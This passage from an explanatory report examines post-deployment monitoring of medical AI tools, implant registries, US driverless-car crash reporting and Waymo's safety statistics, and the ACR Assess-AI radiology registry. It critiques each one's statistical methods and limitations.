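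The study was also smaller than planned. According to the interim account, nearly 3,000 patients were expected. The protocol called for at least 400 X-rays in each category, with men and women as separate categories, but Glasgow's 564 images are too few to include 400 of each.

### Unusual images and shifting outputs

To find unusual inputs, the team used an image model to turn each X-ray into a long list of numbers, then condensed each list to 27 numbers that kept 88% of the variation. They measured each X-ray's distance from the average using Hotelling's T², which accounts for how the numbers vary together. To set the cut-off, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the Leeds images, found the distance that 90% of images fell below in each, and chose a value near the top of the 1,000 results.

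A cut-off set in this way flags a little under a tenth of the images it is based on, whatever their quality. Here it flagged 78 of the 898 images, or 8.7%. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as poor positioning, implants or artefacts, but their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78, or 85%. They do not report how many of the other 820 images had such problems, so their results cannot show how well the method separates good images from bad. The method picks out unusual images within a collection, but it does not test whether this month's images differ from last month's.

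The team applied the risk-adjusted CUSUM described in the previous section to the AI outputs, but charted positive outputs, such as "mediastinal mass present", instead of errors. For each finding, a model used the patient's age and sex to estimate the probability of a positive output. The team used one chart to detect a doubling of the odds and another to detect a halving. The team simulated 5,000 runs of stable performance for each finding and set the thresholds so that about 5% of runs would give a false alarm.

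Most findings stayed stable at Leeds. One vendor's tool began to report diffuse upper airspace opacity more often than expected, and both aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta less often. The other vendor's tool reported mediastinal mass more often.

These four alarms may be due to chance. If the two tools reported 40 findings in total, there would be 80 charts, each with a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, so about four false alarms would be expected. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of charts. They also suggest that so few alarms would spare staff from alert fatigue, but an insensitive monitor would also raise few alarms.

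It is unknown whether there was anything to detect, because neither vendor updated its software during the study, the team planted no fault, and nobody compared the tools' outputs with correct diagnoses. The four alarms therefore cannot be counted as successes or as false alarms, and the charts that raised no alarm may or may not have missed a problem.

### Over-reliance or learning

FAMOS's remaining signal concerns the people who use the AI. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays apiece, in ten sessions of 18 over three months, and accepted or rejected the AI output. To accept it, a reader had to agree with every finding the tool reported.

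At Leeds, agreement started at about 72% and stayed level. At Glasgow, the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, a statistically significant trend (p = 0.02). But the evidence for a general rise is weak, because the statistical model fitted a separate starting level for each reader but a single trend for all of them. Of the four Glasgow readers, one's agreement rose, another's fell and the other two showed no sustained change. No reader's individual chart crossed its limits. The difference between the Leeds and Glasgow trends is of borderline significance (p ≈ 0.05, calculated from the published figures).

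Even a real rise in acceptance could reflect either automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent judgement, or readers learning when to trust the tool. If the AI outputs were fully correct for only 70% of the X-rays, readers who accepted 83% must have accepted at least 13 wrong outputs in every 100. But if the outputs were correct for 90%, readers who accepted only 71% at the start were rejecting many correct ones, and the rise may have been an improvement.

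The Glasgow readers were trainees who fitted the sessions around their clinical duties, some of them at night, while the Leeds readers were mostly experienced radiographers working in the daytime. Tired readers may rely on a machine more, but trainees also have more to learn. Two sites are too few to separate the effect of experience from that of working hours.

In the final paper, Luis and colleagues conclude that, without ground truth, their design cannot distinguish automation bias from well-placed trust. A future study could do so by inserting known wrong outputs into the sessions and checking whether readers accept more of them over time. Early accounts were more confident than the evidence allowed. The MHRA first wrote that the Glasgow trend "may suggest a susceptibility to automation bias", but later in the same document described it as an identified pattern of over-reliance. The MHRA's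 *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) presents the detection of over-reliance as something the pilot had demonstrated. In Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology*, the company's chief executive writes that one site "showed higher automation bias".

### Experiments with known shifts

Other teams have tested whether monitoring methods could detect changes they already knew were in the data. Most of these methods compare an earlier batch of cases with a later one and don't require knowing the correct diagnoses.

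Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied the shift in imaging data when COVID-19 arrived. They also created artificial shifts by adding patients of one kind to the later batch. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used hospital records and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They compared patient groups, types of hospital, and periods before and after known changes. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, created artificial shifts in eye images from a screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Their most successful method trains a second AI model to tell earlier images from later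 ones. If the model does better than chance on images it was not trained on, the two batches differ.

| Study | Data | Detected | Missed or hard to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kore and colleagues | 239,235 chest X-rays from one Canadian hospital group | The first COVID-19 wave, after a delay; 5% extra patients aged 18–35 | Extra inpatients or over-65s below 30%; extra men below 40% |
| Subasri and colleagues | Records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals | Younger patients; nursing-home admissions; a move from community to academic hospitals; changes in the use of two blood tests; April 2020 | Patients' sex; a switch to a more sensitive troponin test; the pandemic period as a whole |
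| Koch and colleagues | 130,486 retinal images | Lower image quality; patients with other illnesses; a shift to one of the less common ethnic groups | Patients' sex, detected 79% of the time after training on 30,000 images |

The methods in all three studies had trouble detecting a change in the proportion of men and women. In practice this matters little, because hospitals record patients' sex and can count how many men and women they see. Koch and colleagues argue that the images themselves should be tested because many important characteristics are never recorded. A sensible dashboard would therefore count the characteristics that the hospital records and use image tests for the rest.

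Batch size limits how quickly any of these tests can work. Kore and colleagues needed batches of 4,000 X-rays to detect the extra men and could not detect them at all with batches of 500. A large hospital group might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months. Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients for reasons the team could not explain, so a monitor might protect some groups better than others.

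Many of the shifts introduced in these tests were cruder than those a hospital is likely to see. In the ethnicity tests, Koch and colleagues filled the later batch entirely with one group. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes control charts that detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays in a simulation of 60 days with 100 images a day. A monitoring method must at least detect shifts like these, but success is little evidence that it would detect a gradual change in a mixed population.

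As the previous section noted, input drift need not reduce performance. Kore and colleagues also tracked their model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen case with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived, although the patients clearly had. Kore and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of monitoring performance alone, but it might also mean that the shift did little to impair the model's detection of the 14 findings it looked for. The labels, extracted by software from radiologists' reports, covered those findings but not COVID-19 itself, so the AUROC could not have shown how the model handled the new disease.

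A shift in the patient population is still worth investigating when measured performance looks steady, because the test sample may no longer match the patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its software every month on 90 men and 10 women, to match its patients. Suppose the software is wrong for 8% of the men and 20% of the women, so the sample's error rate is about 9%. If the patients become 90% women and the hospital keeps the same sample, the dashboard will still show 9%, while the true rate will be about 19%. An alarm about the change in patients would prompt staff to redraw the sample.

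Some of the detected shifts came with worse performance. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a model that checks feeding tube position on X-rays performed worse after sudden changes in the scanner's manufacturer, the patients' ages or the hospital department. A statistical test detected all three changes. Subasri and colleagues found that the changes in blood testing lowered their model's AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

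Other results from the Toronto study need more caution. The paper gives conflicting years for the changes in the two blood tests, so readers cannot check whether the alarms came at the right time. It also reports that retraining the model after each alarm raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. A gain that large is hard to believe without further explanation. The AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to guessing, yet the paper gives values of 0.75 to 0.87 for five groups of diagnoses.

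### The COVID-19 model that ranged from 0.66 to 0.74

Published figures can also suggest drift where there is little sign of it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI governance in American hospitals. When discussing models that may get worse after release, it cites a COVID-19 model whose AUROC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks, varying between 0.66 and 0.74.

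The figures come from *A Prospective Observational Study* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021), which covered 12 hospitals in Minnesota and was first reported as a preprint. The model began scoring chest X-rays in live use in November 2020. The team measured its performance in the first week and again in weeks 8 to 19, when it scored 5,335 images, 258 of them from patients with confirmed COVID-19. The range of 0.66 to 0.74 comes from splitting these later images into four batches of about 1,334 each.

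| Dates in 2021 | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 January | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| 12–20 January | 0.66 | 0.60–0.74 |
| 21 January–1 February | 0.70 | 0.62–0.78 |
| 2 February–18 March | 0.74 | 0.65–0.83 |

Each batch had only about 65 positive cases on average, and the intervals overlap heavily. A rough test based on them gives a p-value of about 0.6, so chance alone would often produce this much variation. The last batch also had the highest value, which does not suggest a decline. The data therefore support Sun and colleagues' report of no significant drift. But the intervals are so wide that the study could easily have missed a real fall of 0.05, so it does not show that performance was stable.

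The drop at the start of live use was more informative. The model scored 0.70 in its first week, compared with 0.80 on the same hospital system's X-rays from July 2020 and above 0.95 on public datasets, which the team calls unrealistic. Part of the drop may be because the live test was harder, since it left out patients already known to have COVID-19. Even so, a hospital that had relied on the public datasets would have learned more from one week of live data than from watching for drift over the next four months.

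*Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model* describes a model that predicts which people infected with COVID-19 will go to hospital or die. In a replay, the model's AUROC held up moderately well, but the share of its high-risk flags that proved correct fell from 15–22% in the period up to mid-2021 to below 7% in the last six months. Doctors using the same cut-off throughout would have seen far more false alarms. A dashboard that showed only the AUROC would have given them little warning, because the AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients.

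### From an alarm to a patient

Replays can show that a dashboard runs on hospital systems and how large a chosen shift must be before a given test detects it, but not that monitoring reduces harm, because the patients' care was over before the monitor ran. An alarm helps only if staff investigate it, find the cause and fix it before more patients are affected. Luis and colleagues did not evaluate any corrective action. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), a report of a workshop on FAMOS, likewise concludes that monitoring alone cannot determine whether a product is safe, and that someone must follow up the alerts.

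Evidence from tools in live use is scarcer. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most studies of performance over time have used research or registry data, and warns that performance may differ in live use, where some data become available at different times. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a blood-culture prediction tool for a year from October 2021, comparing its predictions with the actual results. The AUROC averaged 0.78 and no measure crossed its control limits, even though the patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. The result is reassuring about the tool, but because there was no decline to detect, it provides little evidence of how well the monitoring would have worked if the tool had failed.

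To find out whether monitoring protects patients, researchers would have to compare missed diagnoses, delays and injuries in hospitals that use it and similar hospitals that do not. Serious harms are rare, so the comparison would need many patients. A trial of that size is possible. Luis and colleagues cite LungIMPACT, a randomised NHS trial with more than 90,000 chest X-rays, although it tested whether AI should decide which X-rays doctors read first, not monitoring.

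## Outcome records for medical implants and driverless cars

Finding out whether a product injures people more often than its alternatives requires records of how many people came to harm, how often people used the product, and what happened to similar people who used something else. Tests on stored hospital data cannot replace these records. Registries of medical implants have collected them for more than twenty years. Among AI systems, driverless taxis come closest to having such records, because American companies must report their crashes and one also publishes its mileage.

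### A device for closing arteries

Cardiologists often reach a blocked heart artery through the femoral artery in the groin, and then have to close the puncture. Some use an implanted closure device called Mynx, which doctors suspected of causing more complications than its rivals. *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) tested this suspicion with data from the CathPCI Registry, which covers about 90% of American procedures to open heart arteries. The study compared 73,124 patients who received Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013 with patients who received other closure devices.

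Doctors choose the device, so the two groups might have differed from the start. *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, a follow-up by the same team (Majithia, Matheny and colleagues), explains how the matching worked. A statistical model estimated each patient's probability of receiving a Mynx, called a propensity score, from 15 facts about the patient and procedure, such as age, sex, diabetes and the number of vessels treated. The software then paired each Mynx patient with someone whose score differed by no more than 0.01 and who had received another device within six months. The matching cannot correct for anything the registry does not record, such as the exact position of the puncture.

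Every three months the system added new records, matched the patients again and compared the complication rates. It issued an alert if the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. To account for the repeated analyses, the team widened the intervals with the O'Brien–Fleming method, which requires much stronger evidence in early analyses than in late ones.

| Outcome before leaving hospital | Mynx | Other devices | Relative risk (95% interval) |
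|---|---|---|---|
| Any vascular complication | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.59 (1.42–1.78) |
| Bleeding at the puncture that needed treatment | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.34 (1.10–1.62) |
| Blood transfusion | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.23 (1.13–1.34) |

The alert for vascular complications came after nine months of data and persisted. Resnic and colleagues then confirmed all the alerts in 48,992 patients treated later, which makes a false alarm very unlikely. No single doctor could have noticed the problem, because a cardiologist who used Mynx on 200 patients a year would have seen about one extra complication every 15 months.

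When Majithia and colleagues added patients treated from July 2009 onwards, the alert appeared a year earlier, in the third quarter of 2010. They estimate that a recall at that point might have avoided between 952 and 1,035 complications, but this is too high. The complication rate was 1.20% for Mynx and 0.73% for other devices, so all 109,857 Mynx patients in the extended study had only about 516 more complications than expected at the other devices' rate. The estimate seems to count every complication after the alert, including those that would have happened with another device. The excess after the alert was probably about 370.

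Majithia and colleagues write that nobody has fully established what should follow an alert, and that the options range from better training to a recall. The original alert was based on nine months of data ending in September 2011, but the results did not appear in a journal until 2017.

### A metal hip that failed early

The Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) was a metal-on-metal artificial hip from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. It came in two versions, one for resurfacing the hip joint and one for conventional total hip replacement. Wear between the metal surfaces released tiny particles, which could cause pain and inflammation.

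Joint registries measure failure by counting revisions, which are repeat operations on an artificial joint. Australia's national registry receives a form for almost every hip and knee replacement. Each month its software looks for operations on the same joint of the same patient and links the revision to the original implant. Another program flags implants with unusually high revision rates. The registry's staff analyse these implants in detail and review the results with a panel of surgeons. This process identified the resurfacing version of the ASR hip implant in 2007 and the conventional version a year later.

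*Five-year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (2011) reports registry figures showing that 9.3% of patients with the conventional version had needed a revision within five years of surgery, compared with 3.4% of those with other conventional hips. For the resurfacing version, the figures were 10.9% and 4.0%. The conventional version also did worse than other metal-on-metal hips, so the type of bearing alone could not explain its failures. A surgeon who had implanted 20 of them would have seen, on average, about two revisions in five years instead of one or none, and could easily have mistaken the difference for bad luck.

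DePuy took about three years after the first Australian warning to withdraw the ASR hip worldwide. According to the timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019), the registry for England and Wales first reported high revision rates in 2009, and the ASR left the Australian market late that year. In 2010 DePuy and the British regulator were still issuing guidance on how surgeons should position the implant. By the time DePuy withdrew it that August, about 93,000 patients had received one, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Maniatopoulos and colleagues put the ten-year revision rate at 44%, while British guidance calls for less than 5%.

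### The American crash-reporting order

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which a human driver must supervise. It applies if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it includes crashes that happen just after the system hands control back to the driver.

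NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. The current requirements appear in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
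| 15th of the following month | Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something | No report |

Before the amendment, operators of automated driving systems had to report any physical contact. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports and dropped a one-day deadline for some crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the decision to stop requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which the most serious outcome was that the car had to be towed. In May 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the order for three years without further changes, and it plans to turn the order into a regulation.

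Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, analysed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from before the amendment, and in 429 of them the automated vehicle was standing still. Companies no longer have to report many minor crashes of this kind, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had become safer.

The order does not require companies to report their mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, asked NHTSA in a letter to collect monthly mileage by location (IIHS, 2026). NHTSA refused. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and it can request mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for finding defects, since one well-described crash may reveal a fault, but the public cannot calculate a crash rate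 without mileage. Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, found 41 driverless crashes by Cruise and 64 by Waymo that people might have reported to the police. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because Cruise, which has since stopped operating driverless cars, had not published the necessary mileage.

The reports also come from the companies. In 2024 NHTSA announced a settlement with Cruise, which had failed to fully report a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA compares company reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, but in 2026 it rejected proposals for independent verification.

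### Waymo's safety dashboard

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a dashboard that it updates as new crash reports come in. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The dashboard includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
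|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. The difference also varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. In many rear-end crashes, another driver hits the Waymo. In the IIHS data, the Waymo was the car in front in 13 two-vehicle rear-end crashes and the car behind in two.

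To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so comparing their crash rate with a human rate based on the number of crashes would make them look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

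Waymo next adjusts the injury benchmark for crashes that people never report to the police. A government study estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so there are about 100 in total for every 68 reported. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Finally, Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their overall rate is 2.8. For robotaxis that do 70% of their driving there, the benchmark should be 4.8. A fleet with a rate of 3 would look slightly worse than human drivers without this adjustment and much better with it. The method cannot adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

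### An independent comparison and its uncertainty

Teoh and colleagues did not use Waymo's method. They reduced 1,692 crash records to 977 separate incidents, left out those that were not really crashes, took place off public roads or involved manual driving, and read the descriptions of the remaining 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 of them, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos between 2021 and 2024. The rate comparison is short enough to work through:

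- Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 50.0 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles
- Rate ratio: 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, or 68% fewer crashes for Waymo

An analyst can estimate the uncertainty by treating crashes as independent random events. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is then √(1/64 + 1/901,525), or 0.125. Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.28. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by that factor gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40, matching the published one. Almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, so more data on human drivers would hardly reduce it. With only three crashes involving cyclists, the interval for that ratio is 0.38 to 3.69, which is too wide to show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous for cyclists.

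The interval accounts for chance but not for uncertainty about which crashes to count. Only 25 of the 64 were classed as a definite yes, and counting those alone would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample, however trivial, would make it 83% higher than the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues appear to have counted too few crashes, although they checked their judgements against mentions of the police in the reports and concluded that they had probably counted too many. Police were involved in only 16% of the crashes they rejected, but that is about 92 crashes. Adding the police-involved crashes among the 159 they kept gives a total of about 180. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, from 159 to 180, its rate would still be about 64% lower than that of human drivers.

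### Why fatal crashes need so many more miles

The human drivers in this comparison had 4,895 fatal crashes, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. The reports contain no fatal Waymo crash from that period, but the human drivers would also have a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

Suppose robotaxis crash half as often as human drivers. To have about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, they must drive the distance over which human drivers would have about 25 crashes of the type being studied.

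| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police | 4.06 | 6 million |
| Non-fatal injury | 1.49 | 17 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 1.1 billion |

Waymo says it does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. That explanation is weaker at 271 million miles than it was at 50 million. At the human rate in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A count of none or one would be significantly lower, but two or three would not. Waymo does at least count deaths in its figures for serious injuries, so fatal crashes are still included in the results.

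### Objections to the comparison, and the replies

One objection is that Waymo chose its own benchmark. Waymo responds by citing its peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and data files that let anyone repeat the calculations. After the IIHS study came out, Waymo said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the results supported its own. The IIHS team used a different method, but it relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and two of its members had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

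The two benchmarks also differ greatly. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5 of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than its benchmark. The IIHS figures imply 76% fewer, based on only five Waymo crashes. When minor crashes are included, they imply 35% fewer. Waymo has fewer crashes than either benchmark, but the size of its advantage in a given city depends heavily on which one is used.

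The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody has good figures for the miles driven by sober, attentive people. It cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that included a stricter comparison, with drivers of recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers overall. Teoh and colleagues consider both standards legitimate, but warn that a rate below the human average does not by itself make a driverless car "safe".

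The adjustment for unreported human crashes is uncertain too, because it applies a national estimate to individual cities, where reporting habits may differ. But it cannot explain most of Waymo's apparent advantage, since removing it altogether would lower the injury benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the advantage from 82% to 74%.

Empty driverless cars also complicate injury comparisons, because fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed show the same 82% reduction as injury crashes.

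The results also apply only to the places and conditions where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The dashboard's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers have little snow. Waymo acknowledges these limits and plans to report freeway driving separately once it has enough miles. Teoh and colleagues add that the results may not hold for Waymo's future cities or other companies.

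Waymo's weakest reply is to the objection that its dashboard combines the miles driven by every version of its software. Waymo argues that recent miles dominate the total, that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that it assesses each new version before release. But a cumulative total can hide a sudden deterioration. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes over the latest 10 million miles, which is two or three weeks of driving at the pace of spring 2026. There would be about seven extra injury crashes, and the advantage on the dashboard would fall only from 82.1% to 81.5%. A chart of those 10 million miles alone would show about 13 injury crashes instead of the usual seven, which would be a good reason to investigate. Waymo could publish such a chart, because it knows which version each car was running.

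### What AI in other settings lacks

Implant registries and crash records work because the harm is easy to count. A repeat hip operation or a deployed airbag is hard to dispute and can be linked to a particular product. Harm from a bleed detector is harder to count. In the invented hospital used earlier, the software missed six bleeds in a month, but radiologists reported all six, so the misses may not have hurt anyone. If a patient did get worse after a late alert, the bleed itself might have been the cause. For a mental-health chatbot, even linking the records is difficult, because the company has the conversation while a hospital learns of the suicide attempt.

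The amount of use may also be unknown or hard to define. A hospital can count its scans and a chatbot company can count its conversations, but a conversation about a recipe carries little risk of contributing to a suicide. The rate of such harm might be better measured against conversations with people at risk of suicide, and someone would have to decide who belongs in that group. Waymo could adjust its benchmark because American authorities estimate how much people drive and where. They have no similar figures for how often people in distress turn to a friend or a doctor, or seek no help.

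Finding a comparison group is often the hardest part. Suppose that in one year, 200 of a chatbot's 100,000 users go to hospital after harming themselves, twice the rate in the general population. The chatbot might be harming people, or it might attract people who were already in danger. If 300 of 100,000 equally distressed non-users went to hospital for self-harm, the chatbot might even be helping. Researchers would need to match users and non-users on earlier mental health, as the Mynx study matched patients on medical condition.

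The natural comparison for the bleed detector is with similar hospitals that do not use it, so a registry would also need those hospitals to report how quickly they found bleeds and what happened to their patients.

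## A national registry of radiology AI results

Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched in November 2024, has a narrower aim than earlier implant registries. It collects records from hospitals that use AI on medical scans and compares each AI result with the radiologist's report instead of the patient's later outcome. According to ACR's *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*, it should show radiology departments how their AI tools perform over time and compared with identical or similar products at other sites. AI developers can also get reports.

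### One head scan's route through the registry

In the invented example described earlier, the bleed detector flagged a 71-year-old woman's scan, and the radiologist reported no bleed. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a program called ACR Connect, which runs inside the hospital, would assemble her record and provide tools for removing anything that identifies her. The registry requires only one piece of protected health information, the date of the scan. The hospital is responsible for removing the rest, and staff can preview the data before they send it.

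To turn the report into a yes or a no, the College then sends it to a large language model with a short question asking whether the radiologist reports a bleed inside the skull. The model must answer "positive" or "negative", and for this report the answer would be "negative". The College calls such answers surrogate ground truth because a language model inferred them and no radiologist checked them. The model's answer stands in for the report, which itself stands in for the state of the patient's brain.

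When the AI result is positive and the radiology report is negative, the registry counts the scan as discordant. Hospitals see the effect in a chart that the College updates every month. *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes a display for one AI product and one use, with a star for the hospital's concordance and a circle for the national figure. Hospitals cannot see each other's results, but they can compare themselves with groups of sites that share their region, type, trauma level, or urban or rural setting.

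To find out why a case is discordant, staff have to re-identify the patient by downloading the registry's coded records and matching the codes to patients behind the hospital's own firewall. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes a program called the Forensics App, in which a reviewer can see the scan, the report and the AI output, and send feedback to the registry. A reviewer who opened the woman's scan might notice the small bleed and conclude that the software had been right. This local review is the most valuable part of the system, because only the scan or later evidence can show whether the AI or the report was wrong. The review would probably come too late to help her, but the department could learn from it about the cases its radiologists miss.

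A separate, continuously updated report shows whether the AI result, the image data and the radiologist's report have all arrived for each scan. This check matters because if one scanner's reports stopped arriving, any errors on that scanner would drop out of the concordance figure, and the hospital's performance might appear to improve.

### Reading the national benchmark

The chart also shows a 95% confidence interval around the national rate, which readers could easily mistake for the normal range for a hospital. The interval measures only the precision of the estimated national average. Suppose the national concordance for a product is 97%, from 100,000 scans. The usual interval would run from about 96.9% to 97.1%. A hospital with 1,000 scans a month and a true rate of 97% would fall outside it in about four months out of five, by chance alone. The normal monthly range for a hospital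 of that size is about 96% to 98%. As more sites join, the national interval will narrow, and ordinary hospitals will fall outside it even more often.

Differences in case mix also complicate the comparison. The invented hospital's concordance was 98.4% when 3.6% of scans had a reported bleed. At a trauma centre where 12% of scans had one, the same software with the same error rates would have a concordance of about 97.1%. Comparing trauma centres only with each other removes some of this effect, but hospitals in the same category can still have quite different patients.

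### Uses, fees and participation

By May 2026 the registry supported at least twelve uses, according to the College's announcement as published by The ICE Community:

- **Head and neck:** bleeding inside the skull, blockage of a large blood vessel, pressure from a mass in the brain, obstructive hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain) and fractures of the neck.
- **Chest and abdomen:** blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs, fluid around the lungs, misplaced tubes and free air in the abdomen.
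- **Measurements and grades:** bone age and breast density.

Concordance is harder to define for the last group. A bleed is present or absent, but someone has to decide how close two estimates of a child's bone age must be to count as agreement.

The fee depends on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, ranging from $1,500 for an organisation with no more than five of each to $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each. Organisations new to the College's registries also pay a one-time $500 registration fee. ACR Connect is free, and Coombs and colleagues expect most of the staff time to go into the initial installation and later changes such as scanner upgrades.

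Some time after the registry's launch, Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were signing contracts or connecting their systems. By then, 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI, the College's recognition programme for organisations that manage AI well. The College's announcements of May and July 2026 do not include a newer count of participants in the registry. If only a few health systems contribute data, the "national" figure for a particular product may come from one or two of them.

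In 2026 the College's Data Science Institute published an article on the registry's technical design in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. The summary in ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* covers how concordance is measured, how language models label reports, the central benchmarks and the local review of discordant cases, but includes no results. Coombs and colleagues, two of whom work for the College, describe a hypothetical scanner upgrade that lowers an AI tool's concordance and leads staff to contact the vendor. There appear to be no published results showing that Assess-AI has detected a failing AI tool or improved any patient's care. For now, the case for the registry depends on whether concordance would reveal a failure.

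### When the AI and the radiologist miss the same bleeds

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed. The AI and the radiologist both find the same 45, both miss the same five, and neither raises a false alarm. The registry would show:

| Measure | In the registry | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI got right | 1,000 of 1,000 appear right | 995 of 1,000 |
| Bleeds the AI found | 45 of 45 reported bleeds | 45 of 50 actual bleeds |

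Concordance is 100%, and the registry counts all five errors as agreement. The local review would miss them too, because there would be no discordant cases to review. To find them, someone would have to recheck the 955 scans that both called clear, or learn from later scans that some of these patients had been bleeding.

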